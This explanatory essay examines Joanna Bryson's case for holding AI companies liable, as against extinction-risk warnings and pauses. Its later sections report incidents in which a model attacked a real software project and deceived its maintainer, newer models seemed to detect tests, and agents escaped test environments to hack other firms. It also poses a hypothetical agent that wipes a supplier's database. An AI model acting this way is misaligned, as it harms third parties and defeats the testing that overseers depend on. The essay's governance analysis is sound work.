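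A day after the extinction statement, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan published a more careful objection, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that if the signatories thought AI like today's could wipe people out, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. They believed most signatories probably thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could predict. In that case, they argued, more urgent risks deserved more weight, such as growing inequality and the use of AI by power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies.

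The dilemma applies more to the company heads than to Bengio. He argued for acting quickly because societies take time to adapt and laws take time to pass, and even a distant danger can need early work if the remedy is slow. Price (2023), a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected to press articles that dismissed the danger as "purely hypothetical". A nuclear war between great powers is also hypothetical, yet governments spend a lot of money trying to prevent one.

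These replies all show that a person can care about both kinds of risk. But the distraction argument is about everyone else's attention, so the signatories' good intentions do not refute it.

### Does attention really move?

The first step in the chain is the easiest to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the desired result. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then reported how concerned they were about different risks.

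Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms, such as biased software, stayed about as high as before. If catastrophe crowded out other concerns, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that extinction stories make the public forget about present harms, but they can't settle what happens in a parliament. A survey participant can give every risk the top score, while a committee has limited time. If it has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four on future systems, six are left for hiring software and facial recognition, even if every member worries about those as much as ever. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, while legislators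 lived through months of coverage. And lobbying depends on who gets a meeting with the minister, which can't be learned by surveying the public.

### Legislators and lobbyists

Governments' responses in 2023 were mixed. In Brussels, lawmakers addressed the new worries alongside the old ones. At *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?*, an event held that spring by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, the host said ChatGPT had forced the EU to rethink the AI Act. In April, members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied publicly to the pause letter. They rejected its more alarmist statements but promised rules for very powerful AI and called for a world summit. The final Act kept its rules for AI in areas such as hiring and policing, and added duties, absent from the 2021 draft, for developers of general-purpose models. President Biden's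 executive order also covered both present harms and newer worries, with instructions on algorithmic discrimination and safety tests.

The critics have a better example in Britain, where the government devoted its November 2023 summit to the most advanced models. In an open letter, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups protested that the summit had shut out the workers and communities AI affected most and concentrated too much on remote existential risks.

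Lobbying against AI rules began before either warning. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed EU officials in 2022 not to class general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as high-risk. It made the ordinary commercial argument that the model was not high-risk in itself, even if some of its uses were. Also in June 2023, Bloomberg quoted Bryson in a story headlined "Big Tech Wants AI Regulation — So Long as Users Bear the Brunt".

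The limits on governance work that Bryson faced at the Global Partnership on AI also involved no talk of extinction. According to Backovsky and Bryson, the first Trump administration insisted on a clause that barred the partnership from "normative" work, meaning anything that might oblige countries to make laws. The steering committee then took the clause to mean that experts could not study governance at all. Bryson fought this for about three years before taking a break from the partnership. This all began in 2020, well before the pause letter.

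So companies and governments can weaken AI rules even without extinction warnings. The warnings may still have made this easier after 2023, but a handful of cases is too few to tell. A better test would compare hearing time, amendments and lobbyists' meetings before and after spring 2023, ideally across countries where the warnings received different amounts of attention.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in *Expert Comment* in October that when AI companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public that funds it should demand more than promises of economic growth.

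### The charge against the AI Security Institute

Bryson made her most specific claim about the industry's influence in the September 2026 post. She wrote that one of the two things that had made her so angry was finding out that the industry had "bamboozled the UK" into paying £100 million a year for technology lobbyists in its AI Security Institute. The institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

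She gave no source for this. The figure matches the £100 million that the British government announced in April 2023 for the taskforce that later became the institute, but that was initial funding, not an annual budget. "Lobbyists" is also the wrong word for most of the staff, who are civil servants in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

A milder version of it deserves an answer. The institute hired some of its first senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has relied on companies to let it test their models voluntarily. Inspectors who need a company's permission to inspect it, and who might want to work there one day, have reasons to be lenient. Bank supervisors have struggled with the same problem for decades. But a government that hires nobody from the industry risks lacking expertise, a problem Bryson knows well. She and Backovsky reported that some of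 the partnership's experts thought companies did not take governments seriously because governments knew too little about the technology. The two also praised the atomic energy agency for having its own expertise. In 2023, many of the people who knew how to test the largest models worked for the companies that had built them.

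## Is holding companies accountable enough to keep AI under control?

Instead of a pause, Bryson proposes treating AI like any other manufactured product, so that the organisation that made it or the one running it should have to answer for any damage it causes. In her 2018 statement to British parliamentarians, she said that the key role of legislation was to maintain human accountability, which "will motivate transparency and security, helping us NOT lose control". A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to find out what its systems are doing, and it has a better chance of stopping them once it knows.

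### Why nobody should trust AI

Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. Software is not a person's peer, so on this definition nobody can trust it. She argues that nobody should need to, because engineers can build an AI system so that people know how likely it is to perform its assigned task, "and only that task". Bryson (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, a set of lecture slides, takes the same attitude to powerful organisations. She defines accountability as a society's capacity to trace responsibility, and transparency as the way to achieve it, "not an end in itself". By that standard, a company could publish all its code and still not be accountable if nobody could use the code to work out who had made a bad decision.

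Bryson rejects the common objection that AI is too complex for companies to be held accountable for it. She argues that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the brains of the people in them are far harder to inspect than any software. Institutions keep accounts and logs of who did what and why. She gave the example of driverless cars, writing that after every death, the world had known within a week what the car perceived and why it acted as it did.

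That was too generous. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and federal investigators took about two months to publish a first account of what its software had detected. The records eventually showed what went wrong, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The test driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Bryson wants companies to face heavy financial penalties. In August 2026, Bill Gates published an essay on AI that mentioned a "credible plan for slowing down AI". Bryson suggested a rule that corporations "get charged a fortune" if they don't ensure that their products are governable, maintainable and safe to use. She also took Gates to be proposing taxes on robots, and objected that robots can't be counted. The owner of a warehouse where one program controls 50 machines could declare 50 robots or one, and a software agent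 can start a thousand copies of itself for a minute. She wrote that governments should tax the people making the money. She thinks governments with good governance and adequate taxes could also keep ahead of criminals who use AI, partly by using AI themselves.

### Keeping responsibility with people

An AI system with legal personality could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has raised the option. It doubted that any current system was advanced enough, but expected governments to consider legal personality more often if the technology progressed quickly, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

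Bryson thinks holding the AI itself accountable would be a disaster, first of all because punishment would not work. The law deters people because they suffer when they lose their liberty, status or property. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call this requirement "a guaranteed responsiveness to penalty". A developer could write a program that treats a fine as a loss, but could also rewrite it the next day.

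She has also called AI legal persons "the ultimate shell company". Suppose a firm registers its agent as a legal person and gives it €10,000. If the agent then does €2 million of damage, the victim can collect only €10,000, and the firm can register another agent. Bryson (2026) adds in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* that if people gave responsibility to anything they can manufacture and copy quickly, it would become "just a vector of power for capital". Whoever could afford the most machines would have the most legal persons on their side.

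Companies are legal persons too, and they don't suffer either. But the law can hold the people who own and run them responsible, and the Law Commission thought that AI persons would probably need something similar. Making an AI a legal person would do little harm if its owner had to pay all its debts, but it would also do little good, since the law could simply make the owner liable instead.

Responsibility can disappear without any change in the law. If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, the clerk may blame the software, the manager the supplier, and the supplier the office's data. Schmitz and Bryson call this arrangement an "ethics sink". They insist that it results from design decisions about both the institution and the technology, and they want people to regard such designs as plainly negligent. Their remedy requires clear lines of human accountability and staff who can check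 that the system works. They add that an office should not use AI where it would undermine the office's legitimacy or long-term stability.

The requirement that staff can check the system matters most. A clerk who has to approve 300 machine decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, so the clerk can be blamed for the decisions without having had time to control them. Bryson extends the principle well beyond government. After Gates proposed reserving some jobs for people, she answered that the real reserved jobs "are responsibility for every organisation and endeavour".

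### An agent that damages a stranger's systems

Suppose a retailer rents an AI agent to update its stock records. The agent needs a figure that a supplier has not sent, so it breaks into the supplier's server and wipes a database, without the retailer having asked it to do either. This costs the supplier €2 million, though it never agreed to deal with the agent.

Under Bryson's scheme the agent itself answers for nothing. The claim goes to the company that built it or to the retailer that ran it, and each is liable unless it can prove due diligence. In her 2018 article, Bryson listed the records this would take:

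- what code the developer wrote, when, why and who wrote it
- which software, data and hardware went into the system
- what tests the developer ran before release
- how the responsible organisation monitored and maintained the system in use

Her driverless-car example implies one more record, a log of what the agent perceived, how it interpreted that and why it acted.

These records would settle many cases. The developer would pay if its own tests had shown agents forcing their way past access controls and it released the product anyway, and the retailer would pay if it gave the agent passwords that the instructions said to withhold. A company that kept no log could not prove its diligence and would lose by default, so it would gain nothing by choosing not to check.

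Bryson's rules conflict if both companies did everything properly and the agent broke in anyway. She wrote that the manufacturer or the operator must be accountable for "any damage" a product causes, but also that proof of due diligence should clear them. If diligence is a defence, the supplier bears the €2 million. Strict liability would solve this by making a producer pay even if it was not careless. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products works roughly this way and covers software, but only individuals can claim under it, so the supplier would have to rely on other law.

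The size of the penalty also matters. If an incident costs the victim €2 million, but victims can trace such damage to the right company only one time in four, a company that merely has to compensate them expects to pay €0.5 million per incident. It will not spend €1 million to prevent one. The penalty would have to be €8 million for the company's expected cost to match the harm. This is a good argument for charging "a fortune". It is also a good argument for compulsory logs, because a €2 million penalty would be enough if victims could always trace the damage.

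### How old is AI safety?

By Bryson's account, Bostrom said at the 2018 event that people had taken AI safety seriously for about five years and that a few groups were now working on it. "This is false and drives me insane," she wrote afterwards. In her view, AI safety is part of software safety, which engineers have worked on for decades under the name "systems engineering". Her doctorate was on this subject, and she had a paper in a 2002 symposium on safe learning agents.

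Systems engineers who work on aircraft or power stations don't expect any component to be perfect, and they list the ways a system could fail, limit the damage from each failure, test the parts and the whole, and monitor the system once it is running. Bryson and Theodorou argued in 2019 that the legal and technical problems of keeping control of AI are "fairly well understood", and that the real difficulty is finding the political will to assign responsibility. In a comment published by the University of Bath, Bryson conceded that engineers sometimes make mistakes and that nobody can guarantee they won't.

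Alignment researchers doubt that the technical problem is so well understood. An engineer can specify what a car's brakes must do and test whether they do it. The rules a large language model follows come from training rather than from an engineer, and it is very hard to measure whether the model does what the user intends. A company could therefore want to behave responsibly, and fear the penalty for failure, without knowing how to make its system reliably pursue the intended aims. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) wrote that there was no guarantee people could control AI with superhuman abilities.

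The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has catalogued arguments against worrying about AI, including the argument that regulation will prevent the problems. His answers are not addressed to Bryson, though he cites two works that she co-wrote: the paper on biased software and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report to which he also contributed. Bryson thinks her main contribution to the report was insisting on the words "use of" in the title. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) puts the burden of proof on developers, as Bryson does. But Bryson would excuse a developer that showed it had worked carefully, while Yampolskiy wants proof that the system itself will be safe, whatever it learns and wherever people use it. He doubts that anyone can supply that proof.

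An incident in July 2026 gave both sides some support. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off, when the model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When staff replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, it attacked just as often. It often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

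Bryson's scheme easily handles part of this, because people chose the settings and investigators know which organisation they worked for. But the model did not perform its assigned task "and only that task", and it attacked even though it could say that an attack was harmful.

Another result is more awkward for her argument. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may be better at detecting tests. Due diligence relies largely on testing, which is good evidence only if the product behaves the same way outside the test. Volkswagen engineers programmed some diesel cars to detect emissions tests, and the company paid tens of billions of euros as a result. But if a model learns during training to detect tests, there may be no deliberate decision to punish and no engineer who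 knows about it.

OpenAI's response to a different failure fits Bryson's view better. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, which the nuclear and offshore oil industries have used for decades. OpenAI could have taken most of these measures earlier, which suggests it lacked the will more than the knowledge.

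Still, containing a model does not make it safe to use outside a contained environment, and companies sell agents so that customers can use them outside it.

### Damage too large for a fine

A penalty can compensate the supplier in the example above, but it cannot make up for human extinction, which would leave no court to impose it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make a general version of this point in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a later and longer survey that lists no work by Bryson. They argue that because AI may advance in jumps, liability and market pressure after the event will work less well, and some of the effects may be hard to reverse. Their examples are fairly modest, such as lost privacy and physical accidents.

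Holding companies accountable can fail to deter even harms far smaller than extinction, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Imagine a company worth €500 billion that is considering a project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing €100 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the world is €100 billion. But the company can lose at most €500 billion, so its expected loss is €0.5 billion, 200 times smaller. Raising the fine does not help once it exceeds everything the company owns.

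Bryson also proposes a good deal of prevention, alongside penalties after the fact. In 2023 she and Meeri Haataja warned that the EU's AI Act could become "window-dressing", aimed at punishing a few big companies after the event. They said it should work as product law that steadily improves practice. In a guide for Belgian policymakers, Bryson argued that process audits, which check how a company builds its systems, would themselves reduce harm. Her publications page summarises both papers. The international agency she proposed with Backovsky is also a preventive measure.

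Bryson's position is close to the less famous part of the pause letter, which also asked for auditors and regulators. She and the signatories still disagree about what should happen when nobody can show that a system is safe. They wanted development to stop, while she wants a heavy charge, which might have the same effect if it were large enough and came early enough. However, auditors can only catch dangers that somebody knows how to recognise.

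Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that AI companies have weaker incentives to be careful than companies in other industries, and that competition weakens those incentives further. Bengio describes "a veritable gold rush" that could be worth quadrillions of dollars. Liability helps here because a rule that applies to every company protects careful ones from losing business to careless rivals, though not to rivals in countries without the rule.

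Bryson's answer is competition law and cooperation between governments. In slides hosted by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, she says that antitrust law was originally meant to keep companies "manageable by a democracy", and that enforcement happens between peers. A state weaker than the company it regulates cannot enforce much. OpenAI's eleven-day pause shows that a leading company can stop, at least briefly, without waiting for its rivals.

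### Who has paid so far?

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, AIhub (2026) brought five AI researchers together to discuss the case. Rina Dechter wondered why nobody had intervened after the first of what she said were thousands of incidents. Marija Slavkovik compared the talk of "rogue agents" to the excuse of an owner whose badly trained dog, on a weak leash, has bitten a child in a playground. When Dechter pointed out that both companies had already admitted responsibility, Slavkovik asked what had happened next. "Nobody's taking them to court, yet," said Tom Dietterich. Many people expected responsibility to be hard to trace with AI, but here it has been fairly easy, and the companies have still not been penalised.

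Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

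The companies may have a defence. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes from a test is in the real world, even though nobody meant to test it there.

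The dispute exposes a weakness in treating AI as a product. Product law mostly applies only once a company puts something on sale, and these agents did their damage during testing. Bryson's approach could repair this weakness, since ordinary laws on negligence and computer misuse still apply before a sale and legislators could narrow the exemption. But the pause letter was aimed at training, where product law applies least.

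The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which is better suited to cases where a company misleads its customers than to cases where its agent breaks into a stranger's server. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Bryson predicts that accountability will have this effect, but so far the company has only forecast it.

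Yampolskiy expects little from such efforts because laws against hacking, viruses and spam have worked badly. The comparison is a bit unfair, because spammers hide, while the leading AI companies have offices, shareholders and bank accounts. The comparison fits better when an anonymous user runs an agent. Dietterich therefore wants every agent to carry a cryptographic identity, so that people can tell whose it is and shut it down.

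Large companies have other ways to resist. Bryson and six colleagues studied every complex merger case that the European Commission handled between 2005 and 2020. They found evidence that companies had learned to swamp officials with expert economic reports, a tactic the researchers called "spamming the regulator". They warned that this could win a merger more favourable treatment than it deserved. An AI company could use its own models to write such reports.
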